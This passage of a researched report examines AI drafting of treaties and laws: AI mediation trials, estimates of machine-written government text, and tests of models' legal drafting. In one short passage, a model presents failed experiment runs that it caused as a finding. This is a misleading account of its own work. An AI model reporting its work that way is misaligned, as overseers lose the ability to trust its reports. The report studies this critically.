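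Groups also moved closer together. The team scored agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise of about eight points equals roughly one person switching in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't move closer. An exploratory analysis found a similar shift in the rounds that the human mediator won, which suggests that the shift came partly from private mediation itself rather than from the machine.

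The team repeated the main results with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review, is wrong to describe the whole sample of 5,734 as representative, because the team recruited most participants through a crowdsourcing site. The review also mentions a later study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. That study didn't show anyone an AI's statements, so it doesn't measure what people would think of the result.

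Critics have mostly accepted the numbers and objected to the aim. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two sharper objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion, so using a machine to search for the most agreeable statement rests on a misreading of him. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe's objection is somewhat weaker for treaties, because delegations meet to agree on a text, but Palomo Hernández's is stronger, since a voting rule that suits a discussion of the voting age may be quite wrong for sovereign states.

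### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues worked with people who had far more at stake than the Habermas Machine's participants. They partnered with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. More than 100 peacebuilders took part: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

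Each group first held a dialogue of its own, to establish what it valued and what it would not accept, and the organisers shared the common points with the others. About 120 people then joined a dialogue across all three groups. Each dialogue began like the UN's, with anonymous answers and votes. Software then looked for answers that appealed across the divide. One test used the lowest level of agreement in any group:

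score of a statement = the smallest of its agreement rates across the groups

A statement's score is the percentage who agree with it in the least supportive group. If 95% of one group, 92% of the second and 60% of the third agree, the statement scores 60. A statement with 80%, 79% and 78% scores 78, although its average is lower. Group size doesn't affect the score, which mattered because the organisers expected unequal numbers and didn't want to turn anyone away. They also used a second test, borrowed from the system that selects fact-checking notes on the social network X, which estimates how much of a statement's support is unrelated to which side the voter is on.

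A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then listed the separate ideas in the selected answers and wrote a clear version of each, under instructions to keep the participants' own wording. Local language experts compared the results with the originals, and a panel with members from every side had to approve the text. The participants then voted on each finished statement, and AI was not used to count the votes.

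They agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. All three groups ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84% support. Konya and colleagues say the model took a few hours to do a kind of synthesis that can take the parties months.

One of the most useful pieces of drafting came from people, though. The Israeli Jewish group had listed "the justification for the attack on October 7" among the things it would not accept. At the review of that dialogue, some worried that this would prevent discussion of why the attack happened. The discussion settled on a distinction between justifying the attack, which meant claiming it was morally right, and explaining it, which meant analysing its causes. Only justification was ruled out. A model could have suggested the same distinction,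 but the group would still have had to decide that it was what they meant.

The agreement is impressive, but the participants were self-selected peacebuilders, and the organisers warn against treating it as the view of Israelis or Palestinians in general. The project also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the same people would have agreed on less with a good human editor. It does show that people on opposite sides of a war can accept a model's wording when they can change it and vote it down.

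### From group statements to treaties

The Science paper suggests contract negotiation and conflict resolution as future uses of the Habermas Machine, but these are still far from drafting a treaty.

The machine succeeded at bringing groups together partly because participants in both trials spoke for themselves and could change their minds. A delegate usually can't change her position without her government's approval. If the chair's draft persuades her that her government is wrong about fishing quotas, she is still bound by her instructions and has to call the capital.

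Participants in the Habermas Machine trials had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Delegations routinely open with demands they expect to drop, and the system would treat these as real preferences and might even reward them. Its first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, exactly the minority's average share of a group, but after the round of criticism the weight rose to 0.36. That is a reasonable way to treat a minority when participants are honest, but delegates would notice fairly soon that objecting increases their influence. Rankings offer some protection because a delegation can't gain by exaggerating how strongly it dislikes a clause, but it can still rank a text it could accept last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes sometimes rewards a false ballot, unless one voter always decides the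 outcome.

Both systems evaluate statements one at a time, while treaty negotiators trade one provision for another. A government may accept a stricter emissions target only because another article gives it money. A designer could have the system rank whole packages, but it would then need information on how much money each government would want in return for a given target, which governments take care to hide.

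Private talks also offer the best case for a machine mediator. Parties sometimes tell a mediator what they won't tell each other, and a mediator who knows everyone's real limits can see a deal that the parties can't. A machine could hold a hundred such conversations at once, but governments might not confide in it. Whether they would depends more on who runs the servers than on how well the machine writes.

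The voting rules would need changing too. Many negotiations proceed by consensus, so one determined government can block a text, but the Habermas Machine's election can pick a statement that one participant ranked last. The lowest-agreement score that Konya and colleagues used looks closer to diplomatic practice. But if every state is its own group, a draft scores 100 when all accept it and zero otherwise, so a draft that one state rejects scores the same as one that fifty reject.

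The hardest problem may be vagueness. Konya and colleagues warn that people agree more easily on bland statements than on specific ones, so a system that searches for agreement will tend to find bland statements, which are a poor basis for a peace agreement. Their results partly fit this. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity got at least 93% agreement in every group. A demand for specific action by one government, to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, had the lowest figure of the ten, though it was still very high at 84%. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues expect the same problem if their system has to please very large groups.

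Agreement on a demand for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages leaves the terms of both open. To reach their ceasefire deal in January 2025, negotiators for Israel and Hamas had to settle how many prisoners Israel would free for each hostage, in what order, and where Israeli troops would stand in each phase.

Diplomats use vague language on purpose, and a system that is good at finding wording everyone can accept might be good at this constructive ambiguity. But the delegates who voted for Resolution 242 understood the effect of omitting "the" before "territories". If a model produces a vague phrase because the phrase scored well, two governments may sign without noticing that they read it differently, and later have a dispute they did not choose to risk.

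The trials support some diplomatic uses much better than others. A joint declaration or the preamble of a treaty resembles a group statement, and a system like these could plausibly help to write one now. The trials offer very little evidence on whether it could help with articles that specify who must pay what by when.

### Tools for one party and tools for all

Dmitriev's model would work for Russia, while the Habermas Machine is meant to work for everyone in the group. The same underlying language model could do both jobs. The two uses differ in whose instructions the model follows, whose confidential papers it reads and who sees the output before it circulates. A tool for one party should be loyal to that party, while a shared tool should be impartial, so the same behaviour can be right in one and wrong in the other. For example, Russia could reasonably object if its assistant softened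 Russian proposals, without telling Russia, to make them fairer to the other side.

A drafting tool used by only one party is an easier case than a shared one, because the other side doesn't have to trust it. The other side treats a Russian proposal as Russia's own, whether a lawyer or a model drafted it. The delegation using the tool bears most of the risk, for instance if a delegate misses a concession in the model's draft.

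Language models could help small delegations a good deal. Climate and trade talks run in several rooms at once, and a country that sends three people can't follow them all. Large delegations already have staff to compare each evening's draft with the last one and mark new bracketed text that affects the country's instructions. A model that did this for a small delegation would let its members decide which rooms to sit in.

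People who expect to be cheated have to be able to trust a tool used by all parties. Tessler and colleagues (2026) consider this problem separately for each part of their system. The list of candidate statements has to include ones that each side would like, the predicted rankings have to be equally accurate for everyone, and the voting rule has to be fair. The rule is the easiest to inspect, since anyone can recount the ballots. The predictions worry them more, because language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or another language. At the UN, that would affect a large share of the delegates.

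Konya and colleagues had a language model write statements in Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic, sometimes with English instructions and examples and sometimes with translated ones. In blind comparisons, native speakers always preferred the statements written with instructions and examples in their own language. A conference secretariat that set up its drafting tool in English could therefore unintentionally put some delegations at a disadvantage.

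They addressed distrust mostly through rather laborious human work. Representatives of each side reviewed the questions before participants saw them, the statements before the vote, and the results afterwards. The team that processed the data included both Israelis and Palestinians. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the rankings that the system predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes. This would suit diplomats only if no delegation could see another's predictions, because knowing what other governments would settle for is a large advantage in a negotiation.

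The difficult cases fall between the two kinds of tool. A host government might lend the conference a drafting assistant, or a chair might use a model supplied by their own ministry. Delegations would see a text that looks neutral but not the standing instructions given to the model. Delegations may also suspect a human chair of following undisclosed instructions, but they can ask the chair why a phrase was moved, and they have usually known the chair for years.

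*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and gives each participant an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. It argues that machine mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read and respond to every draft. A delegation of three has exactly this problem, and AI representatives could let it take part in ten meetings at once. But a human delegate who receives a proposal that the instructions don't cover can ask for a break and call their government. Ten AI representatives would each receive several such proposals in an afternoon, and the three delegates would have to answer them all or let the model guess.

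## How much official text is machine-written

Researchers have tried to measure how common AI drafting is from the published texts, because case reports can't show this. They have rough estimates for press releases, speeches and parliamentary motions, but very little evidence for statutes and regulations, and apparently none for treaties.

### The mixture estimate

It is often impossible to tell whether a model wrote a particular page. Estimating the machine-written share of ten thousand pages is easier, because models use some words much more often than people do. The frequency of such a marker word in a large collection is a mixture of two frequencies:

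observed = (1 − a) × human + a × machine

Here a is the share of sentences that a machine wrote. Solving for it gives:

a = (observed − human) / (machine − human)

Suppose a word appears in 0.2% of human sentences, 2.2% of machine sentences and 0.5% of the sentences in the collection. Then a, the share of machine-written sentences in the collection, is (0.5 − 0.2) / (2.2 − 0.2), or 15%. The calculation doesn't show which sentences are machine-written. Actual studies use many words and look for the value of a that best fits them all.

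The human frequency usually comes from texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the estimate can be wrong if people's habits have changed since. If people have picked up the marker word and now use it in 0.3% of their own sentences, a falls to 0.2 divided by 1.9, or about 10.5%. One extra use per thousand human sentences lowers the estimate by nearly a third. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that word counts can't separate machine text from text by people who have absorbed its style, as some English speakers already have. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), by contrast, found signs that researchers avoid the best-known marker words, and recommends counting very common words, such as "is" and "are", which few people think to adjust.

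The frequency of words in machine text is uncertain too. Nobody knows which models and prompts the writers used, so researchers have to generate their own sample of machine text and count the words in it. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, note that two teams using this method on the same computer science abstracts got estimates of 35% and 18%.

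They avoid the problem by calculating a minimum. A word can't appear in more than 100% of machine-assisted texts, so putting 100% into the formula gives the lowest possible share. The word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when earlier trends predicted 33%. If people's own use of "these" had followed the earlier trend, at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25%, of the abstracts had a model's help. With larger sets of words, the method gave 89% for full papers. That figure isn't comparable to a share of sentences, because it counts every paper with signs of a model's help anywhere in it.

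### United Nations press releases

The best-known estimate for an international organisation comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They collected 15,919 press releases from January 2019 to September 2024 from the English-language websites of 97 UN country teams. To produce sample machine text, they had a model reduce older documents to outlines and then expand the outlines into full text, roughly as an official might use a model to draft from a list of points.

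Models had written or substantially modified an estimated 3.1% of the text in the first quarter of 2023, 10.1% by the third quarter, and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. Country teams in Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest share, at about 20%.

The team also tested the method on human and machine text mixed in known proportions, and it consistently overestimated the machine-written share. It estimated 2.5% when there was no machine text and 13.1% when the true share was 10%. Adjusted for this error, the 13.7% estimate for late 2024 would correspond to slightly under 11%, and the 3.1% estimate for early 2023 to almost nothing.

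Liang and colleagues nevertheless suggest reading their results as a lower bound, because the method misses machine text that people have edited heavily. Both corrections are reasonable, but they point in opposite directions, so the estimate should probably be no more precise than "about a tenth". The blends can't settle the matter, because the researchers generated the machine text in them and nobody had heavily edited it.

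Growth slowed in 2024, either because most willing users had already started or because newer models were harder to detect. The figures are now two years old and cover press releases, which aren't binding. But they show that staff at a cautious institution were using models for official text within a year of ChatGPT's release.

### Parliaments

Other researchers use a detector and count how many documents or passages it flags. A detector is software that classifies text as human or machine-written. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one for the British and Swedish parliaments. They trained it on texts from before 2021 and on versions that current models had written from summaries of those texts. The detector gives each word and pair of words a weight, then adds up the weights. For example, "United Kingdom"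 counts towards a machine author and "UK" towards a human one.

They applied it to 4,209 British texts and 13,565 Swedish ones published between 2021 and April 2026. The Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals by members of parliament. The paper also calls the British texts motions, but they are written statements, which ministers use to put announcements on the record.

| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
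|---|---|---|
| UK statements, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK statements, 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The figures for 2021 and 2021–22 are almost certainly false alarms, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. False alarms may also have become more common over time. The British paragraph figure rose to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so ministers had presumably changed their subjects or style. Even if false alarms had kept increasing at that pace, they would explain less than half of the rise by 2026. The increase in machine text is very probably real, though its size is less certain than it appears in the table.

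The same figures show that a detector like this is too unreliable to justify accusing an individual minister. In 2023 it flagged 4.4% of British statements. If it was still wrong about 3.5% of human texts, most of those flags were mistakes. By 2026, when machine text was more common, only about one flag in five would have been a mistake. Chalmers University of Technology's press release *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reported the Swedish result as around 300 motions written with the help of chatbots, without subtracting the roughly 30 expected false alarms.

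Two estimates of the share of AI-written speeches in the US Congress differ by a factor of about four. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check the Congressional Record from 2023 onwards and found that AI had largely written about 3% of floor speeches. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, used a different detector and classified 12.2% of floor remarks from January to mid-August 2026 as likely AI, up from 8.4% in 2025.

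The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods and include different kinds of text. Decker's figure nearly doubles if it includes speeches with some AI text, and Gillham left out remarks of 100 words or fewer. The rest of the gap may come from the detectors. Gillham runs the company that sells one of them, and Pangram gave Decker free use of the other.

Decker's more striking figure is the 26% for extensions of remarks, the congratulations, tributes and commentary that members add to the record in writing. It makes sense that staff would hand this work to language models first, since a tribute to a retiring fire chief takes time to write and its wording has no legal force.

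Some people count a single phrase instead of using a detector. PoliticsHome found that speakers in the British Parliament had used the phrase "I rise to speak" 601 times so far in 2025, against 227 in the first eight months of 2023. But the 2024 election brought in hundreds of new members, who may have learned the phrase from one another rather than from a language model.

Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, tried something similar with 146,239 press releases from members of Congress. The share containing an em dash with no spaces around it rose from about 13% in 2021–23 to 24.8% in 2025. Czuma treats the result as exploratory because the study failed one of its preregistered checks, and warns that staff turnover after the 2024 election might explain part of the rise. The study doesn't estimate how often models use the dash, so it can't show what share of the releases was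 machine-written. If models caused the whole increase, the minimum formula would imply that they were used in at least 14% of the 2025 releases.

### Bills and regulations

There is far less evidence about legally binding texts. Decker also ran every bill proposed in the same two Congresses through Pangram, but didn't publish the share it flagged. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because House lawyers rework faulty AI drafts before members introduce them, so a detector would be testing text the lawyers had revised.

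Atkinson and O'Bryan's *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) comes closest to measuring machine writing in regulations. They ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 American and Chinese government documents from 2021 and from 2024 to April 2026. For each source, they calculated the average fraction of a document that Pangram flagged. Federal Register documents that mention AI showed no sign of machine writing.

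This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sample had only 86 Federal Register documents from 2026, and these included notices as well as rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan also truncated documents at 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 from the Federal Register. A final rule's codified text comes after its preamble, so in the longest rules the cut probably removed the binding part. They stopped collecting documents in April, three months after ProPublica reported the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini, so few of those rules could have appeared by then.

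The Chinese results were higher. The detector flagged an average of 13% of each document from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet there, and 11% from the science ministry. The regulator's sample mixes rules with news and commentary, so the 13% figure doesn't show how much of China's internet rules a model wrote. The paper prints one heavily flagged example from this regulator, an essay praising a new policy. There is also little independent evidence on how well Pangram works in Chinese.

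Government websites seem to contain less machine text than commercial ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, 5.8% of .gov pages, few of which are laws, contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 29.5% of .com pages.

### Surveys

Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of American public-sector employees told Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that they used AI at work, up from 17% in mid-2023. The 43% includes people who used AI only a few times a year, for example to polish emails. The share who used it at least a few times a week was 21%.

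ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, announced a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, which found that over 70% used AI. The sample included India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so the difference from Gallup's figure may partly reflect a real difference in AI use. Neither result separates the few people who draft legal text from the teachers, nurses and clerks who make up most of a government's workforce.

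The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, polled participants at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 about their parliaments' use of AI. None said theirs had reached an advanced stage, according to the IPU's *From vision to action* (2026). A few months later, the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) described staff and members using commercial AI tools informally, before any rules were in place.

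The two findings are consistent, because a parliament can truthfully report that it has hardly started using language models even if half its members' staff use chatbots. The uses that parliaments report, which Unbias the News has charted, include drafting bills and amendments. But such a list would not distinguish a parliament that tried a model on one amendment from one that used it every day.

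A survey of legislative counsel would be much more useful. Researchers could ask how many of last year's bills began as a model's draft, how many of those drafts came from outside the office, and how much of the model's wording was kept. No such survey seems to have been published, though many drafting offices are small enough to survey in an afternoon.

### What the methods miss

Editing can hide a model's work from a detector. Suvanto and colleagues replaced several words in one machine-written sentence with synonyms, and their detector still flagged it. When they asked Gemini to make the text sound more human, one version narrowly passed. An official may need only one more prompt to hide a model's involvement, and a drafter who carefully rewrites the output may hide it unintentionally.

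Light editing by a model is also hard to detect. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a model proofread a text raises the estimated machine share only slightly. This is fine for a scientific paper, since few people mind a model correcting punctuation, but in a statute the estimate would miss small edits that change the law.

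Legal style causes a more basic problem, because the mixture estimate relies on people and models writing differently, and both copy the standard phrases of earlier laws. If the marker word appears in 0.20% of human sentences and 0.22% of machine ones, the formula divides by 0.02 instead of 2.0. Three extra uses in 100,000 sentences, which could easily occur by chance, would then raise the estimate by 15 percentage points.

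Lawsuits show a similar effect. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for stylistic signs of AI in complaints filed in US federal courts. After chatbots arrived, the share with these signs rose by 9.8 percentage points among all complaints and by 13.9 points among those not written on a standard form. People filling in a form may use AI less, or the form may leave less room for it to show. Most statutes are closer to a form than speeches are, so a low reading is weaker evidence of little AI use in a statute than in a speech.

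Even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote the words, not who decided what they should say. The same is true of a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer can build into a model's output. If a minister decides every detail of a licensing scheme and a model writes it up, a detector might flag the whole text. If a model suggests an annual fee and an official types it into an old ordinance by hand, the text looks entirely human.

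## Tests of how well models draft

Researchers have tested the quality of models' drafting in several ways since 2025. Most of the tests used texts that are close to law but are not law themselves, such as diplomats' speeches, explanatory statements for bills, a tribunal judgment and contract clauses.

Attempts to generate legal text began before chatbots. In 2017 Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy used a neural network to generate the text of investment treaties, which suit this method because much of their wording is copied from earlier treaties. A network trained on the standard wording can produce an article that looks right without any information about what the two countries want. Later tests often could not reliably distinguish a text that looks right from one that does what somebody wanted.

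### Predicting what officials wrote

A cheap way to test a model is to hide an official text, have the model write its own version and measure how similar the two are. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, did this with UN Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. Their benchmark, UNBench, has four tasks:

- Pick the country that co-sponsored a draft resolution. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model, was right 73% of the time with two candidates and 46% with five.
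- Say how a given country voted. GPT-4o scored 82% on a measure that gives equal weight to votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, so a model can't do well by always answering "in favour". Only 16 of the 17,430 votes were against, so part of this score depends on very few cases.
- Predict whether the Council adopted the draft. GPT-4o scored 68%.
- Write the speech in which a country explains its vote.

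None of these tasks involves writing a resolution, though writing speeches comes closest. The model received the draft, the votes and any earlier speeches, then wrote a speech that software compared with the real one in two ways. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases the two texts share. Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers that are supposed to represent each text's meaning. The best scores were 0.207 on ROUGE and 0.623 on cosine similarity. Liang and colleagues conclude that models still lack the precise terminology that diplomatic drafting needs.

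They may be right, but these scores are weak evidence for it. The two measures use different scales, so 0.623 on one isn't three times as good as 0.207 on the other. There is also no human score to compare them with, and if an ambassador wrote the same speech twice, the two versions might share few phrases. The meaning score probably doesn't measure diplomatic skill, because Qwen2.5-7B, a very small model, tied for first place on it, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, which had clearly beaten Qwen at all three political tasks.

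Neither measure would be much use for judging a resolution, because "withdrawal from territories" and "withdrawal from the territories" would get nearly the same score. The Security Council's vote in 1967 may have depended on that difference.

UNBench tested models from 2024, which are now very old. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) tested newer ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. All six are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so a ministry could run them without sending its papers to a foreign company. The data come from World Trade Organization meetings at which members complain about each other's trade rules. They cover 1,170 complaints from 1995 to 2026. Each complaint took six meetings on average, and one took 52.

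China, for example, complained at three meetings in 2023 and 2024 about Türkiye's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye first thanked China for its interest, then defended its electric car sector as an infant industry. The model reads the earlier exchanges and China's last complaint, then writes Türkiye's last answer. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 23 out of 100 for wording shared with the real statements and 60 for similarity in meaning. Banerjee and Dasgupta describe the models' statements as fluent and diplomatically appropriate, but with little of the real ones' specific content. Five of the six models wrote statements closer to the real ones when they could read the earlier meetings.

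The models couldn't have inferred all the missing content from the transcript. Between two meetings a government may have consulted its carmakers or decided to drop the tariff, and the transcript wouldn't show it. A human outsider would have had to guess too, whereas a real delegation would tell the model what to announce. UNBench has the same problem, since both benchmarks test whether a model can predict a government's position, while a drafter is normally given the position and has to word it.

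In another task, the models had to work out which country was answering a complaint after the researchers removed every country's name. They got between 81% and 93% right, and all six did better with Western countries. GLM-5.2 was right 97% of the time for Western countries and 91% for the others, while the weakest model scored 92% and 75%. A model that knows less about a country's trade policy will probably be less help to its delegation, though recognising a country is a different task from drafting for it.

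Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested six models on Romanian bills, which come with an official statement of reasons. They gave each model the legal changes in 15 proposals and had it write the statement for each one five times, for a total of 450 statements. Another model then scored each statement from 1 to 5 for how close it was to the official version. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5, all from the second half of 2025, averaged about 4.6. Three of Meta's Llama models, some of them older, averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

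The models did best on routine bills, such as those that carry out EU directives, with an average score of 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual bills, such as one reserving money for a particular religious institution, which averaged 3.93. The gap is larger than it looks because the judge's scores never fell below 3.

This result makes sense because the reason for a bill that carries out a directive is largely in the directive, but nobody can tell from a clause why a senator wants to fund one religious institution. The models wrote plausible reasons anyway, which is the same risk as with the Transportation Department's preambles. Claude Haiku also tended to find the right kinds of argument but support them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

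Fifteen proposals is a very small sample, and the judge scored long answers higher. The three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, so length may explain part of their lead. Lucau and Voicu also found almost no correlation (−0.04) between cosine similarity and the judge's scores, which is another reason to put little weight on UNBench's score for meaning.

### Good style and bad law

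Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, sit an exam in which they have two hours to turn a case file into a written judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave this task to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The team hadn't seen the case before, kept to the time limit and submitted each model's first attempt unedited. The official examiners marked the judgments, and the team then had GPT-4o mark them too, using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

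| Model | Marker | Legal provisions (of 30) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Examiners | 0 | 7 | 37 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examiners | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik | Examiners | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed, since passing requires 50 points and no fundamental errors. The models could search statutes and past decisions, while the human candidates worked from memory. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and according to the examiners, GPT-4.1 "invented a problem not present in the case". Even to the examiners, however, the judgments looked legally sound at first glance.

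The test used one case and gave each model one attempt, and Karp and colleagues don't report how the human candidates did. The models are also about a year and a half old, and current ones would very likely score well above zero on legal provisions. The more lasting lesson is that a judgment can read like a lawyer's work and still be legally unsound. A busy official who takes good style as a sign of sound law will be misled, and better models won't necessarily help if their remaining mistakes are harder to see.

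GPT-4o's marks are arguably the more worrying result, because it gave full or nearly full marks for almost everything even though it had the correct analysis. The best and worst judgments were 29 points apart in the examiners' marking and five points apart in GPT-4o's. Anyone relying on a model to score drafts, as the Romanian study did, first needs to show that the model can distinguish good legal work from bad.

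In the same paper, GPT-4.1 answered narrow questions about 101 past cases with about 98% accuracy, such as when a party filed an appeal and whether it paid the fee. A drafting office could use a model for checks like these well before it could trust one to judge whether a draft is sound.

### Scoring a draft by its worst defect

An exam adds up marks, so good style can partly make up for bad law. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, score contract clauses in a way that prevents this. They rate each clause on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, clarity, completeness, the allocation of risk and formal quality. A 1 means the clause is ready to use and a 5 means it is dangerous. The final score is simply the worst of the nine:

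final score = the highest of the nine severity scores

Suppose a model drafts the fireworks rule from earlier, under which nobody may sell fireworks without a licence. The draft is clear, consistent and well organised, but it doesn't say who issues the licences. Nobody can get one, so the agency has banned fireworks by accident. The draft scores 1 on eight dimensions and 5 on completeness:

average = (8 × 1 + 5) / 9 = 1.44

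worst defect = 5

A clumsier draft that does name the licensing office might score 2 on all nine dimensions. A reader who compares averages would still choose the draft with the accidental ban, because its average is lower. Judged by worst defect, the clumsier draft is better, since its worst score is 2 and the other draft's is 5.

Narayanan and Singh's abstract presents their paper mostly as a protocol, but the paper does report results. They asked four small, cheap models to write 22 kinds of clause, using prompts designed to provoke 34 kinds of failure in contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. They report 8,956 scored clauses in one place and 8,869 in another, and the second figure matches their table of results.

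| Model | Ready to use (1) | Seriously defective (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses scored 5. Most of the problem clauses had middling scores, with 36% of all clauses scoring 3 (ambiguous or risky) and 23% scoring 4. The models did worst on consumer contracts, where they tended to shift too much risk onto the customer. A typical fault was a cap on the company's liability without the usual exception for fraud.

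Scoring a clause by its worst dimension suits statutes too, since well-written definitions won't make a court overlook a missing power. But the rule is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge scoring the clause. Suppose the judge wrongly sees a serious defect 5% of the time on each of the nine dimensions, and these mistakes are independent. A perfect clause would then pass all nine checks with probability 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%, so the judge would fail 37% of perfect clauses. It is worse if the judge overlooks a real defect, as GPT-4o did in Poland, because the worst score is then as misleading as the average.

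Three models did the judging, and people reviewed about a tenth of the results. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the four models tested, but it came last, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own output much. The paper gives no figure for how often the human reviewers agreed with the model judges. The study also didn't use the law of any particular country, which makes it hard to say what counted as legally unsound. The percentages are therefore best used to compare the four models, not to estimate how many clauses would fail in court.

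### Current models, and models as reviewers

The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than most of those in these tests, but there is little direct evidence on how well they draft law. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a broad benchmark of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the benchmark covers legal work but deliberately leaves out government, to concentrate on the fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

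The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on its own staff's work, which isn't legal work but involves a good deal of writing and judgment. In October it gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

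A similar test followed in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

In Epoch's October results, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A drafter who made the same kind of mistake might misread the instructions and then write a very good clause based on that misreading. Epoch's results don't measure how often this would happen with a bill, but they are a reason not to assume that the problem ended with the models of 2025.

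Models also tend to favor their own output when they judge work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models for this bias and found that greater capability doesn't reduce it and can make it worse. This is a problem for any office that wants a model to check clauses it drafted. The model may approve a clause partly because it is worded the way the model would word it, and if a human drafter has fixed the clause, the model may recommend changing it back.

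Using a different company's model for the check is an obvious precaution, but it isn't enough. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o missed the legal errors in all three judgments, and it gave its highest total to Claude, so it wasn't just favouring its own family. It would be safer to ask the second model for things a person can verify, such as a list of every provision the draft cites or every duty without a penalty, than to ask whether the draft is good.

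### The missing experiment

None of these tests compares a model's draft of a statute or treaty article with a professional's draft of the same text, scored by experts who don't know which is which. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the failure rates matter. A model that leaves a serious defect in one clause in ten could be a good drafter or a bad one, depending on whether professionals do so in one clause in five or one in a hundred.

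The experiment would use real drafting instructions for unpublished bills, so that no model could have seen the finished law in training. One group of drafters would work without a model, a second would work with one, and a model would also draft by itself. Some of the instructions should omit details, such as a number, to test whether the drafters and the model ask about the gaps or fill them in without saying so.

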